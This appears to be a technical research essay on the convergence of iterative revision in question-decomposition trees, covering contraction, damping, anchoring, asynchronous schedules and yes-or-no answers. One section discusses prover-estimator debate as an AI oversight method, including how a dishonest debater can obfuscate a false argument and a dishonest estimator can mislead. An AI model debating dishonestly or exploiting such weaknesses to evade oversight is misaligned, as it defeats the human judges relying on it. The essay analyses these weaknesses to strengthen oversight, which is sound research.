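No fraction between 0 and 1 makes the first tree converge, because the damped gain is 1 + 0.2θ, which is always above 1. Whenever g is above 1, moving towards the new total takes overseers away from the consistent one, so a smaller step still goes in the wrong direction. If g is below 1, however negative, a small enough step leads to convergence. For the second tree, any fraction below 0.8 is small enough, and 0.4 reaches 28 in a single round trip.

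The same holds for larger trees when every node is damped. Damping changes each eigenvalue λ to 1 − θ + θλ, and some θ brings all of these below 1 in absolute value exactly when every λ has a real part below 1. In the swinging tree, when all three nodes move halfway at once, each round shrinks the errors to about 0.79 times their previous size.

Damping doesn't change the answers a tree can settle on, because if a revision would leave an answer unchanged, moving halfway to that revision does too. Nor does needing damping necessarily make an answer tree's result poor. Mooij and Kappen mention folklore that if belief propagation has to be forced to converge by damping, the results will probably be poor. That may be sound advice for belief propagation, where failure to converge can be a symptom of a bad approximation. In the original cost tree, if the labour overseer's base figure is wrong by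 1, the consistent total shifts by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43. In the swinging tree, the same error shifts it by only 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The swinging tree needs damping but is less sensitive to the error, because its overseers partly cancel one another's mistakes.

### Overseers who make mistakes

So far the overseers have followed F exactly. Suppose instead that in each round the new state may differ from F(x) by up to ε, measured in a distance for which F is a contraction with factor c. Let E(k) be the distance from the consistent state x\* after k rounds. The next round shrinks the old error to at most cE(k) and adds a new one of at most ε:

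E(k + 1) ≤ cE(k) + ε.

Applying this repeatedly gives

E(k) ≤ cᵏE(0) + ε(1 + c + c² + … + cᵏ⁻¹) ≤ cᵏE(0) + ε/(1 − c).

As the first term shrinks to zero, the bound on the tree's distance from the consistent state approaches ε/(1 − c). The effect of each mistake fades over time, so recent mistakes matter most. When c is close to 1, the tree still settles, but it magnifies small mistakes. If c is 0.5, the lasting error is at most twice the size of a single mistake, but if c is 0.99, it may be a hundred times as large.

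Errors do the most harm when they are always in the same direction. If errors of 1 in the cost tree's total are all upward, the total settles 1.43 too high. Independent errors did less harm because highs and lows partly cancelled. If every labour estimate were too high by the median disagreement that Grimstad and Jørgensen found in real estimates, about 9.3, the total would be 13.3 too high, nearly a third of its proper value.

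The bound also covers overseers who are reliable but follow slightly different rules. If two teams of overseers never differ by more than ε on the same display, and one team's revision map is a contraction with factor c, then any consistent state of the other team lies within ε/(1 − c) of the first team's. Replacing a careful person with a model that closely imitates them therefore has a limited effect in a contracting tree. However, the bound doesn't limit how far the consistent state is from the truth.

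### Anchoring

Damping gives weight to an overseer's previous answer. Anchoring gives a fixed weight to independent evidence, which doesn't change with the other answers. Let evidence eᵢ be available to overseer i, such as the cost of a similar project last year, and let the overseer write

xᵢ = αeᵢ + (1 − α)gᵢ(x),

where gᵢ(x) is the answer that the neighbours' answers alone would suggest. The evidence is the same in any two states, so it contributes nothing to the distance between them. Anchoring therefore multiplies every entry of the influence matrix by 1 − α, and ρ with it.

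The effect is clearest when overseers average one another's estimates of the same quantity. Without an anchor, any estimate they all share is a fixed point. *Nonlinear Fixed Points and Stationarity* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani, 2023) studies a broad class of averaging rules with three properties. If all the inputs are equal, the rule returns that value. Raising an input never lowers the output. Adding the same amount to every input adds that amount to the output. Weighted averages, medians and minimums all have these properties. The last two properties ensure that if no input changes by more than d, no output does either, so mixing in the evidence with weight α gives a contraction with factor 1 − α in the maximum norm. The tree then has exactly one fixed point, however small α is, as long as it is positive.

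A small anchor leaves the overseers close to agreement. Suppose overseer 1 weighs the two current estimates equally, while overseer 2 gives a quarter of the weight to overseer 1's estimate and three quarters to their own. Their evidence suggests 30 and 60, respectively. With α = 0.1 they settle at 47.4 and 51.3, and as α shrinks towards zero both figures approach 50. In that limit, overseer 2's evidence counts twice as much as overseer 1's, because overseer 2 has twice as much long-run influence under the influence matrix. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that such a limit exists for several classes of rule, including smooth ones, but they also give a counterexample where it doesn't. A weak anchor also weakens the guarantees. With α = 0.01, the guaranteed shrinkage is only 1% per round and the bound for mistakes is 100ε.

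Anchoring can also stop a tree from running away, which damping can't do. In the runaway cost tree, any α above about 0.087 brings ρ below 1. Suppose a comparable project cost 60 in total, with 25 for labour and 35 for materials, and each overseer gives these figures a weight of 0.1. Revision now converges, but to a total of 1,275, more than twenty times what any of the evidence suggests. With a weight of 0.5, the total settles at a far more reasonable 75, but labour and materials settle at 43.75 and 46.25, which add up to 90. The anchored overseers would change none of these figures, even though the root's answer is no longer the sum of its parts. Anchoring made the tree converge by changing the revision map, and the original overseers wouldn't accept the new consistent state.

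A result on training generative models has the same structure. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) studies a loop in which a model produces K candidate outputs, a person picks one, and developers train the next model on the picks. The developers may also mix in a fixed reference source, such as real data, with weight α. The state is one probability distribution over outputs rather than a set of answers, and the distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs.

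Picking from K candidates can multiply the distance between two models by up to K. If the models are a distance d apart, we can pair their outputs so that each pair differs with probability d. The chance of any mismatch among K pairs is then at most Kd, and if all the pairs match, the same person makes the same pick from both sets. Mixing in the reference with weight α then multiplies the distance by 1 − α. The update is therefore a contraction with factor K(1 − α), provided that α is greater than (K − 1)/K. This condition requires the reference to make up more than half of the mix with two candidates, and more than 90% with ten. The condition is sufficient, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below the threshold.

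Their bound on mistakes also has the form derived above, ε/(1 − c), where c = K(1 − α). If the people's ratings change by at most η, then ε = ηc/4, and the models drift by at most ηc/(4(1 − c)) over any number of rounds. For two candidates and α = 0.75, the drift is at most η/4.

Without a reference, the loop can converge and still lack this protection. Zhao and colleagues prove that it converges if the first model gives the best-rated outputs some probability, and that it ends up producing only those outputs. But if other outputs are rated almost as highly, a negligible change in the ratings can move the limit to an entirely different set of outputs.

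### Stability in prover-estimator debate

Research on AI oversight uses a condition that looks much like a limit on influence. In a debate, two AI systems argue over a claim and a human judges a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for claims that break down into a tree. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The human directly judges the claims at the bottom of the tree.

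The design responds to a weakness of earlier debates, the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a quick test can show both debaters that a large number, the product of two secret primes, isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and asserting that no range contains an actual factor. One of these assertions must be false, but neither debater can find out which. The estimator in the new design can give each subclaim a somewhat lower probability without finding the flaw.

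This makes an honest prover's task harder, because its argument must survive some doubt about every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in the blog post *Prover-Estimator Debate* that someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with a higher probability, say 95%. Without stability, a dishonest estimator could give a badly wrong probability for the main claim and nearly correct ones for the subclaims, and these probabilities would still seem consistent with one another. Only honest provers need stability, since the estimator can defeat false arguments without it.

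Stability was first defined as a condition close to contraction. If the subclaims' probabilities changed by less than ε, the main claim's probability had to change by less than κε, with κ below 1. (The paper calls this constant ρ, but it is not a spectral radius.) Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, commented under the post that this was a strong requirement. It excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

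That definition was faulty, and a July 2026 revision replaced it. The old version limited the error in each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, which made it unlikely that many subclaims would be wrong together. The new version limits only the overall chance that each subclaim is wrong, so the errors may coincide. An argument is now stable with constant κ if the main claim is wrong with probability at most κε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

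An argument that needs all its subclaims is more fragile than one that needs only a majority. Suppose a main claim has nine subclaims, each wrong 1% of the time. If it needs all nine and their failures never overlap, it fails 9% of the time, so κ = 9. If it needs only a majority, at least five subclaims must fail together. The average number of failures is at most 0.09, so this can happen at most 0.09/5 = 1.8% of the time, which gives κ = 1.8. If the failures were independent, a majority would fail far less than once in a million times, but the new definition doesn't assume independence.

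The corrected κ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims matter. Suppose the main claim would be overturned if every subclaim in some set failed, and they all fail together with probability ε. The main claim then also fails with probability ε. Stability in its present form therefore limits how fast errors grow from level to level but doesn't guarantee that they shrink, so it can't serve as the condition in Banach's theorem.

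Debate can afford this growth because its errors travel one way and the tree has a fixed depth. With d levels of decomposition, an error of ε at the bottom becomes at most κᵈε at the top. If every overseer on the way up also makes a fresh mistake with probability at most ε, the total is at most

ε(1 + κ + κ² + … + κᵈ).

This is the sum that gave ε/(1 − c) earlier, with κ in place of c. The earlier sum was finite because c was below 1, but this one is finite for any κ because the tree has a finite number of levels. For majority arguments with κ = 1.8 and five levels, it is about 41ε, so a 1% mistake rate could leave the root wrong 41% of the time. When answers flow only upwards, the influence matrix has a spectral radius of zero however large κ is, so revision always settles. The size of κ instead affects how accurate the root is after revision settles.

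In debate, training also takes more computation when κ is larger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as 1/κᵈ⁺¹, and that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as κᵈ. Over five levels, κᵈ is about 19 for the majority argument and 59,049 for the one that needs all nine subclaims.

If parents also reworded their questions in response to the replies, errors would go round the tree repeatedly and their sum would have infinitely many terms. Error growth that is tolerable in a five-level debate could then continue without limit. Stability alone is therefore not enough to prove that a two-way tree converges. A proof could also show that the influence passing down is weak enough to bring the gain of every round trip below 1, or that anchors absorb the excess.

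## Does the order of revision matter?

The order of revision can determine whether the answers converge and, when a tree has several consistent states, which one the overseers reach. The order affects only the speed of convergence when the influences between answers are small enough in absolute value that convergence doesn't rely on upward and downward corrections cancelling out. The cost tree meets this condition.

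### Overseers who work at their own pace

So far the overseers have either all revised at once or taken turns. In practice, one person might reply in ten minutes while another is on holiday, and a parent might read a reply that its author has since changed. The asynchronous model allows for all of this. Let t count the events in the tree. When overseer i revises at time t, the new answer is

xᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(x₁(s₁), x₂(s₂), …, xₙ(sₙ)).

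Here x₁(s₁) is answer 1 as it stood at some time s₁, which may be earlier than t, and likewise for the others. The delays can vary between overseers and between visits, and newer versions may arrive before older ones. At all other times xᵢ stays the same.

The model requires every overseer to revise infinitely often and every old version to eventually disappear from every display. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) call this total asynchronism. Delays can grow without limit. For example, Feyzmahdavian and Johansson (2023), in *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization*, allow a delay of a fifth of the time elapsed. After 1,000 steps, an overseer may then see answers from step 800, but none older.

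Chazan and Miranker introduced such schedules in 1969 for solving linear equations on several processors. In *Convergence Theories of Distributed Iterative Process* (1983), Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Athans also applied the model to large organisations. In one of their examples, each division head controls one part of a joint plan and adjusts it after hearing, perhaps late, how it affects the other divisions' costs. They add that people's cognitive limits allow only fairly simple procedures in such settings.

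### Two overseers and three schedules

Suppose that two overseers respond to each other and also to their own previous answers, as workers do when they edit a persistent workspace. We measure each answer by how far it is from the consistent state, so both should end at 0:

x₁ ← 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, x₂ ← −0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂.

If the answers are revised simultaneously, the influence matrix A determines how the error changes. Its eigenvalues are 0.6 ± 0.6i, so its spectral radius is ρ(A) = 0.6√2, and each round shrinks the error to about 0.85 of its previous size.

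If the overseers take turns revising, overseer 2 sees the answer that overseer 1 has just written. Substituting the new x₁ into overseer 2's rule gives x₂ ← −0.36x₁ + 0.24x₂. The eigenvalues for a full round now have absolute value 0.6, so the error shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per round on average.

In the last schedule, each overseer keeps editing their own node until it settles, and then the other overseer takes a turn. With x₂ fixed, overseer 1 stops when x₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, so x₁ = 1.5x₂. Overseer 2 then stops at x₂ = −1.5x₁. One round therefore multiplies x₂ by −2.25.

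| Round | Together | Alternately | Each settles first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1.2, 0 | 1.2, −0.12 | 1.5, −2.25 |
| 2 | 0.72, −0.72 | 0.65, −0.46 | −3.38, 5.06 |
| 3 | 0, −0.86 | 0.11, −0.34 | 7.59, −11.39 |
| 4 | −0.52, −0.52 | −0.14, −0.12 | −17.09, 25.63 |

Every overseer in that schedule always sees the latest answers, so old information doesn't cause the divergence. The cause is the number of edits each overseer makes before the other responds. With two edits in a row each, a round shrinks the error to 0.36 of its size, which is faster than with one. With three, the factor rises to 0.90, and with four it is 1.43, so the error grows each round.

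Either order of revision can fail where the other works. Suppose each overseer overcorrects, so that the influence of their own old answer changes from 0.6 to −0.6. Simultaneous revision still shrinks the error to 0.85 of its size each round, but taking turns now multiplies it by about −1.28 in the long run. Conversely, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *Parallel and Distributed Iterative Algorithms*, mention conditions under which simultaneous revision fails while taking turns is guaranteed to work.

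### A condition that covers every schedule

Let |A| be the influence matrix with all its minus signs removed. Chazan and Miranker proved that linear overseers converge from every start under every totally asynchronous schedule exactly when ρ(|A|) is below 1. Since ρ(|A|) is never smaller than ρ(A), this condition is at least as strict as the one for revising together. In the example above, every entry of |A| is 0.6, so ρ(|A|) = 1.2 and the overseers fail to converge from some start under at least one schedule.

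The condition is sufficient because, if ρ(|A|) is below 1, we can choose units at each node so that the error in any new answer is at most c times the largest error on display, for some fixed c below 1. Suppose that no answer is off by more than D units, including old versions that some overseer may still see. Every answer written from now on is then off by at most cD. Eventually every overseer has revised and the older versions have disappeared, so no displayed answer is off by more than cD. Repeating the argument lowers the bound to c²D, then c³D, and so on. Each stage eventually ends, and the schedule determines only how long it takes.

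The condition is also necessary, because an unlucky schedule can prevent influences of opposite sign from cancelling. Suppose that in the example each overseer has written both 1 and −1 at some point. Overseer 1 writes 1.2 after seeing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and −1.2 after seeing x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −1. Overseer 2 writes 1.2 after seeing x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, and −1.2 after seeing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Each overseer has now written both 1.2 and −1.2, so the schedule can repeat these steps forever, making the values 1.2 times as large each time.

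An ordinary answer tree can fail in the same way even if no overseer looks at their own old answer. Take the cost tree again, but let the materials overseer choose cheaper materials when the total looks high:

R = L + M, L = 5 + 0.6R, M = 40 − 0.5R.

The consistent state has a total of 50, with labour at 35 and materials at 15. If both children revise and then the root does, a total of R becomes 45 + 0.1R, so a total of 40 goes to 49, 49.9 and then 49.99. This converges faster than the original cost tree. But the same tree diverges if the materials overseer is slow and the root and labour overseers settle on consistent values before each materials revision. Starting from a total of 40, materials become 20, and the other two overseers settle on a total of 62.5. Materials then fall to 8.75 and the total settles at 34.4, followed by 69.5 and 25.6. Each round multiplies the error in the total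 by −1.25.

For a root with a single layer of children, ρ(|A|) is the square root of a sum with one term per child. Each term is the product of the child's influence on the root and the root's influence on the child, with the sign ignored. In this tree the sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is too large, although the signed sum is only 0.1. In the original cost tree the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

When overseers aren't linear, it is enough for convergence that F is a contraction in a weighted maximum norm, as El Tarazi proved in 1982. This norm is the largest error after each error is measured in its own unit. The argument with D and cD applies without change. The theorem as stated in *Asynchronous parareal time discretization for partial differential equations* (Magoulès and Gbikpi-Benissan, 2021) even allows an overseer to use several versions of the same answer at once. In an answer tree, this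 could happen if a sub-question includes last week's total while a note beside it gives today's.

Mooij and Kappen's condition for nonlinear overseers requires a single matrix that bounds every influence and has a spectral radius below 1. Bertsekas and colleagues point out that a map with such a bound is a contraction in some weighted maximum norm, so it converges under every schedule, not only when everyone revises at once.

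### Why the sets have to be boxes

Bertsekas extended the argument in 1983 to maps that need not be contractions. His theorem replaces the shrinking distances D, cD, c²D by a sequence of sets of states, X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on, each inside the one before. It has three conditions:

- F sends every state in X(k) to a state in X(k + 1).
- The sets close in on consistent states, so that if we pick one state from each set, the picks can only accumulate at consistent states.
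- Each set is a box, meaning that it allows a certain range of answers at each node and includes every combination of them.

If the tree starts in X(0), every limit point of the revisions is a consistent state, whatever the schedule. If there is only one consistent state and the boxes shrink to it, the tree converges to it. *Asynchronous iterative computations with Web information retrieval structures* applies the theorem to ranking web pages and calls the last of the three requirements the "Box Condition". It combines the other two into a "Synchronous Convergence Condition", because they would be enough if all the revisions happened at once.

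The sets must be boxes because an overseer may see a mixture of answers from different times. In the two-overseer example, the map turns the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 0.85 of its size, so it sends every disc around the consistent state into a smaller disc. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie in the disc of radius 1, but an overseer who sees x₁ from the first and x₂ from the second sees (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Overseer 1 then writes 1.2, an answer that no state in the disc contains. A box, unlike a disc, contains every such mixture of its states.

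No box works for this example. Suppose a box allowed x₁ to vary by up to a in either direction and x₂ by up to b. For F to map the box inward, 0.6a + 0.6b must be less than a, so b must be less than two thirds of a. By the same reasoning, overseer 2's rule requires a to be less than two thirds of b, and both can't be true. According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, when the overseers are linear and each answer is a single number, the existence of such boxes is necessary as well as sufficient for every schedule to converge, so some schedule fails here.

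Bertsekas's theorem doesn't require the answers to be numbers. The proof from the leaves up for trees without cycles is an instance of it. Let X(k) contain all states in which the nodes on the lowest k levels hold their final answers and the other nodes hold any answers. X(k) is a box, and F maps it into X(k + 1).

### When no answer pushes another one down

If no influence is negative, then |A| = A, so ρ(A) below 1 guarantees convergence under every schedule. The original cost tree has no negative influences and a spectral radius of about 0.55, so it still converges to 42.86 even if the labour overseer is away for a month or revises fifty times in a row from an old total.

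In this case, the boxes are easy to construct from two imaginary runs, one starting from answers that are all too low and the other from answers that are all too high, with everyone revising at once in both. Because no overseer responds to a higher display with a lower answer, any state between the two runs stays between them. After an even number of rounds, the boxes for the cost tree are as follows.

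| Rounds | Total | Labour | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 40 |
| 2 | 30 to 60 | 10 to 28 | 20 to 29 |
| 4 | 39 to 48 | 16 to 21.4 | 23 to 25.7 |
| 6 | 41.7 to 44.4 | 17.8 to 19.42 | 23.9 to 24.71 |

Under any schedule that starts in the top row, the answers eventually enter each lower row and stay there. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give the general result, which assumes that F is continuous and has a single consistent state, that a higher display never lowers an answer, and that the first round does not lower the low start or raise the high one. It does not require linear overseers or a contraction.

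The order still affects the speed. With non-negative influences and ρ below 1, a theorem of Stein and Rosenberg implies that taking turns shrinks the error faster per round than revising together. In the cost tree, the per-round factors are 0.3 for taking turns and 0.55 for revising together. But a round of taking turns can take longer, because some overseers have to wait for others. This delay is small in a tree where overseers respond only to their parents and children. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that in networks of this shape, about half the nodes can revise at the same time, and then the other half. In an answer tree, these halves are the even and odd levels. With this schedule, the two methods are equally fast in the cost tree.

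### What a limit on delays adds

Overseers in a real tree usually have deadlines. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a schedule partially asynchronous if, within some fixed number of steps, every overseer revises at least once and every outdated answer drops out of use. Each overseer must also see their own latest answer, which a persistent workspace ensures.

For a map that already converges under every schedule, a limit on delays guarantees a speed. Suppose that F contracts by a factor c in a weighted maximum norm, that each overseer revises at least once in any B + 1 consecutive steps, and that no answer on display is more than D steps old. Feyzmahdavian and Johansson prove that after k steps the error is at most

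c^(k/(B + D + 1))

times its initial size. The guaranteed time therefore grows in proportion to B + D + 1. To reduce the cost tree's error to a millionth, 23 steps are enough if everyone revises at every step and sees current answers. If B + D = 9, the guarantee is 230 steps. With everyone revising at every step but delays growing to a fifth of the time elapsed, it is about 670, and each further improvement costs more, since the bound then falls only as a power of k. If the delays can grow in any way that total asynchronism allows, the tree still converges, but there is no general bound on how long it takes.

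A limit on delays can also determine whether revisions converge. Suppose two overseers estimate the same cost at 30 and 60, and each edit replaces an overseer's estimate with the average of that estimate and the other overseer's last known one. Here ρ(|A|) is exactly 1. If they exchange figures after each has made one edit, they agree on 45 at once. If each makes m edits between exchanges, each moves most of the way to the other's old figure, and the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2/2ᵐ per exchange. With ten edits the factor is 0.998, so agreement is slow but certain. But if they make two edits before the first exchange, three before the next, then four and so on, the factors are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, etc. Their product never falls below 0.288, so the gap never falls below about 8.7, however many times the overseers exchange figures. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use this kind of schedule to show that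 averaging needs a limit on delays.

*Partially Asynchronous, Parallel Algorithms for Network Flow and Other Problems* (Tseng, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1990) proves convergence under any fixed limit, however large, for a class of maps that includes many averaging rules. Revision must never increase the largest error relative to any consistent state, and the nodes with the largest errors must meet further conditions. The paper also gives an example that shows why these conditions matter. If two overseers start from 1 and 0 and always copy each other at the same time, they swap answers forever. If each moves only part of the way to the other's answer, they converge.

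With averaging, the order also affects which answer the overseers agree on. If they start from estimates of 30 and 60 and revise simultaneously, they agree on 45. If they take turns, they approach 50 when the overseer with the lower estimate goes first and 40 when the overseer with the higher estimate does. An anchor removes this dependence because anchored averaging is a contraction in the maximum norm, so by El Tarazi's theorem every schedule leads to the same state.

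Other maps converge only if the limit is small enough. The first pair of overseers above could make three edits in a row and still converge, but not four. If damping makes each edit move only a quarter of the way to the new answer, they can make 15. But no amount of damping makes them converge under every schedule, because many small steps lead to the same place as a few large ones. Bertsekas and colleagues found this in an example where three processors work on one optimisation problem. If all three start at the same value and make many small improvements before communicating, each ends up at about −2 times that value, whatever the step size. If the processors communicate often enough, such a system behaves roughly as if a single processor were running it.

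Waiting for everyone also slows the process. Coleman and Sosonkina (2026), in *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure*, delayed one worker by 100 milliseconds in three numerical problems. The runs were between 2.9 and 16.9 times as fast when the other workers continued with old values instead of waiting, although they needed more work in total. An answer tree could also benefit greatly, since its slowest overseer may take days longer than the rest, but the extra work would matter more because people would have to do it.

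Methods that speed up orderly revision may not tolerate delays as well. Coleman and Sosonkina also tried Anderson acceleration, which extrapolates from several recent states. It kept its advantage on two of the problems, but on a sparse linear system it failed at every setting they tested, because late results overwrote parts of the extrapolated state. *Asynchronous Richardson iterations* (2020) proves convergence for a method that uses the latest change in the answers as well as the answers themselves, but only for parameter values far from those that work best when everyone revises together. An overseer who extrapolates from an upward trend might run into the same problem.

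### Looping over all the workspaces

Ought's suggestion to loop repeatedly over all the workspaces is one of the most orderly asynchronous schedules, since each overseer acts once per loop and sees current answers. If F is a contraction in a weighted maximum norm, the theorems support the convergence part of Ought's claim. The same holds if the system visits workspaces in any order, changes the order between loops, or lets many people work at once without waiting for one another. It can also favour the workspaces that seem most urgent, as long as it never stops visiting the others.

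The same condition means that the system doesn't have to start again when the facts change. Ought planned a second stage in which the system interacts with the world and tracks what depends on outside context. If the price of steel doubles halfway through, some overseers will use the new price before others have heard of it. Once they all know, revision continues from the current answers and converges to the new consistent state.

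A loop may still converge without a contraction of this kind. For linear overseers who follow a fixed order, we can combine one loop into a single matrix and check whether its spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is 0.6 for the first pair of overseers and about 1.28 for the pair who overcorrect. A loop that passes this test can still fail to converge if the system departs from the fixed order, for instance by sending one workspace to four workers in a row.

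A system that visits only stale workspaces might never leave one part of a tree with cycles if it follows each change as far as it goes, as in the chain of diamonds. In the tree with cheaper materials, the root and labour overseers can keep making ever smaller corrections to each other's figures while the materials workspace stays stale. If the total starts at 40, it then approaches 62.5 instead of 50. A loop prevents this because it reaches the materials overseer on every pass. A queue that always takes the workspace that has been stale longest also prevents it.

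## What changes when answers are yes or no, or text?

A yes-or-no answer can only stay the same or flip, so an error can't shrink gradually as it travels around the tree, and an overseer can't damp a revision by moving only partway to the new answer. The answers also can't grow without bound, because each node has only two possible values. The tree either settles or keeps returning to the same states, and it may have no consistent state, one, or several. With text, we also have to decide when two answers are the same.

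### Three trees with two nodes

Take a root and one child, where each overseer either copies or contradicts the other's answer. We write the root's answer first, so (yes, no) means yes at the root and no at the child.

If each overseer copies the other's answer, (yes, yes) and (no, no) are consistent. Starting from (yes, no), simultaneous revision alternates between (no, yes) and (yes, no) forever, because each overseer adopts the answer the other is giving up. If they take turns, they agree after one revision, on no if the root's overseer goes first and on yes if the child's does.

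If the root's overseer copies the child's answer and the child's overseer contradicts the root's, no consistent state exists, because the two answers would have to be both equal and different. Under revision, the root's and child's answers cycle through (yes, yes), (yes, no), (no, no) and (no, yes), whether the overseers act together or in turn.

If each overseer contradicts the other's answer, (yes, no) and (no, yes) are consistent. Starting from (yes, yes), simultaneous revision alternates between (no, no) and (yes, yes), while taking turns makes the tree consistent after one revision. This pair is equivalent to the copying pair, because changing the child's question from "Is the bridge safe?" to "Is the bridge unsafe?" swaps yes and no at that node and turns one tree into the other. When one overseer copies and the other contradicts, no pair of yes-or-no answers is consistent, and rewording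 a question doesn't help. If the answers could be probabilities and contradicting p meant answering 1 − p, that pair would be consistent with both answers at one half, and damped revision would converge there.

More generally, when the number of possible answers is finite and all overseers revise at once, revision always ends in a cycle, if we count a consistent state as a cycle of length one. A tree of n nodes with q possible answers each has qⁿ states, so some state must recur within qⁿ rounds. Because F is deterministic, everything after that state recurs too. The same argument applies when revision loops over the workspaces in a fixed order. The bound is so large that it has little practical use. Twenty yes-or-no nodes have over a million states, and an alphabet of 27 characters allows about 10¹⁴³ different texts of 100 characters.

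### The liar sentence

The pair with no consistent state is a two-person version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) describes a theory of such sentences that Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger conceived independently. They and Nuel Belnap first published it in 1982. The theory repeatedly revises a hypothesis about a sentence's truth value. For the liar, the hypothesis flips forever, while the "truth-teller", "This sentence is true", keeps whichever value it starts with.

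The theory's revision rule corresponds to F with everyone revising at once. One of the encyclopedia's examples, with three sentences, has the shape of an answer tree. The root's overseer answers yes if either child's answer is yes. Child A's overseer copies the root, and child B's contradicts it. The only consistent state is yes at the root, yes at A and no at B. Simultaneous revision reaches it within three rounds from any start, as in this run:

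| Round | Root | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |

Revision of the same tree can go on forever if the overseers act one at a time. Suppose every answer starts as no. B's overseer changes B to yes, and then the root's overseer changes the root to yes. B's overseer changes B back to no, and the root's overseer, who now sees two noes, changes the root back to no. A's overseer acts next, sees no at the root, and leaves A at no. The tree is back where it started, although every overseer has acted and has seen the latest answers. The cycle would have broken if A's overseer had acted while the root's answer was yes. So another schedule may fail to reach a consistent state even when there is only one and simultaneous revision always reaches it.

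In an infinite tree, every answer may eventually settle even though there is no finite stage at which all of them have settled. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an infinite sequence of sentences begins with a tautology, and each later sentence says that the one before it is true. If all of them start out as untrue, the first becomes true after one revision, the second after two, and so on. A further sentence saying that all of them are true stays false at every finite stage, so the theory continues the revision beyond the finite stages.

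### Starting from the bottom

If no is ordered below yes, the revision map is monotone when changing a displayed no to yes never makes an overseer change a response from yes to no. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone map on a complete lattice has a least and a greatest fixed point. *Relative fixed points of functors* (2023) notes that successive approximation can construct both.

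For a finite tree of yes-or-no answers, we start with no everywhere and let all the overseers revise at once. The first round can only change answers from no to yes, and since F is monotone, the same is true of every later round. Each round before the tree settles changes at least one answer, so a tree with n nodes settles within n rounds. The result is the least of the consistent states, because every consistent state is at or above the starting state and therefore stays at or above every state that follows it.

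Suppose the root asks whether a project should go ahead. One child asks whether the sponsor will pay, and the other whether the city has granted a permit. The root's overseer answers yes only if both children do. The sponsor will pay if the project goes ahead, so the overseer of the sponsor question copies the root's answer. The permit's overseer looks up the city's decision. If the city has granted the permit, the root and sponsor answers stay no when every answer starts as no, and stay yes when every answer starts as yes. These are the least and greatest consistent states, and the overseers have no information that favours one over the other.

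Any schedule of revisions that starts from the bottom state leads to the lowest consistent state, even if overseers see old answers. The low-run and high-run argument for the cost tree also works here, with the lowest consistent state itself as the upper limit.

Ought's trees start from "I don't know", which suggests a different order, with "I don't know" below both yes and no. Let overseers give a definite answer only if it would be the same however the unknown answers turned out. Revision then never withdraws a definite answer, and a tree of n nodes that starts from "I don't know" everywhere settles within n rounds. (These answers don't form a complete lattice, since nothing lies above both yes and no, but the climb from the bottom doesn't need a top.)

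This caution gives the copy-and-contradict pair a consistent state, with "I don't know" at both nodes. The drawback is that the tree with children A and B also gets a consistent "I don't know" state, even though it already had a good answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar comparison between the revision theory and Saul Kripke's approach, in which a sentence may be neither true nor false. On most versions of Kripke's approach, all three sentences in that example are neither.

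### A distance between answers that aren't numbers

For numbers, contraction in a weighted maximum norm guaranteed convergence under every schedule, but for yes-or-no answers it covers only trees without cycles. If two states differ only at node j, their distance is the weight of j. Contraction requires them to be closer after one round, so they can then differ only at nodes with smaller weights. Influence therefore runs from heavier nodes to lighter ones and can never return to the node where it started. We need a condition that also allows some trees with cycles.

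Üresin and Dubois found one in 1990 by adapting the box argument to answers of any kind. *A Relaxation of Üresin and Dubois' Asynchronous Fixed-Point Theory in Agda* (Daggitt, Zmigrod and Griffin, 2019) gives a slightly weaker form. As before, F must send every state in one box to a state in the next. The boxes needn't lie inside one another, but F must keep states in the first box inside it. From some point on, the boxes must contain only a single state. The tree then reaches that state in finite time from anywhere in the first box. *Dynamic asynchronous iterations* (Daggitt and Griffin, 2020) compares the first box to a basin of attraction.

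The project tree meets these conditions if the city has refused the permit, even though the root and the sponsor still depend on each other:

| Box | Permit | Root | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | any |
| 1 | no | any | any |
| 2 | no | no | any |
| 3 | no | no | no |

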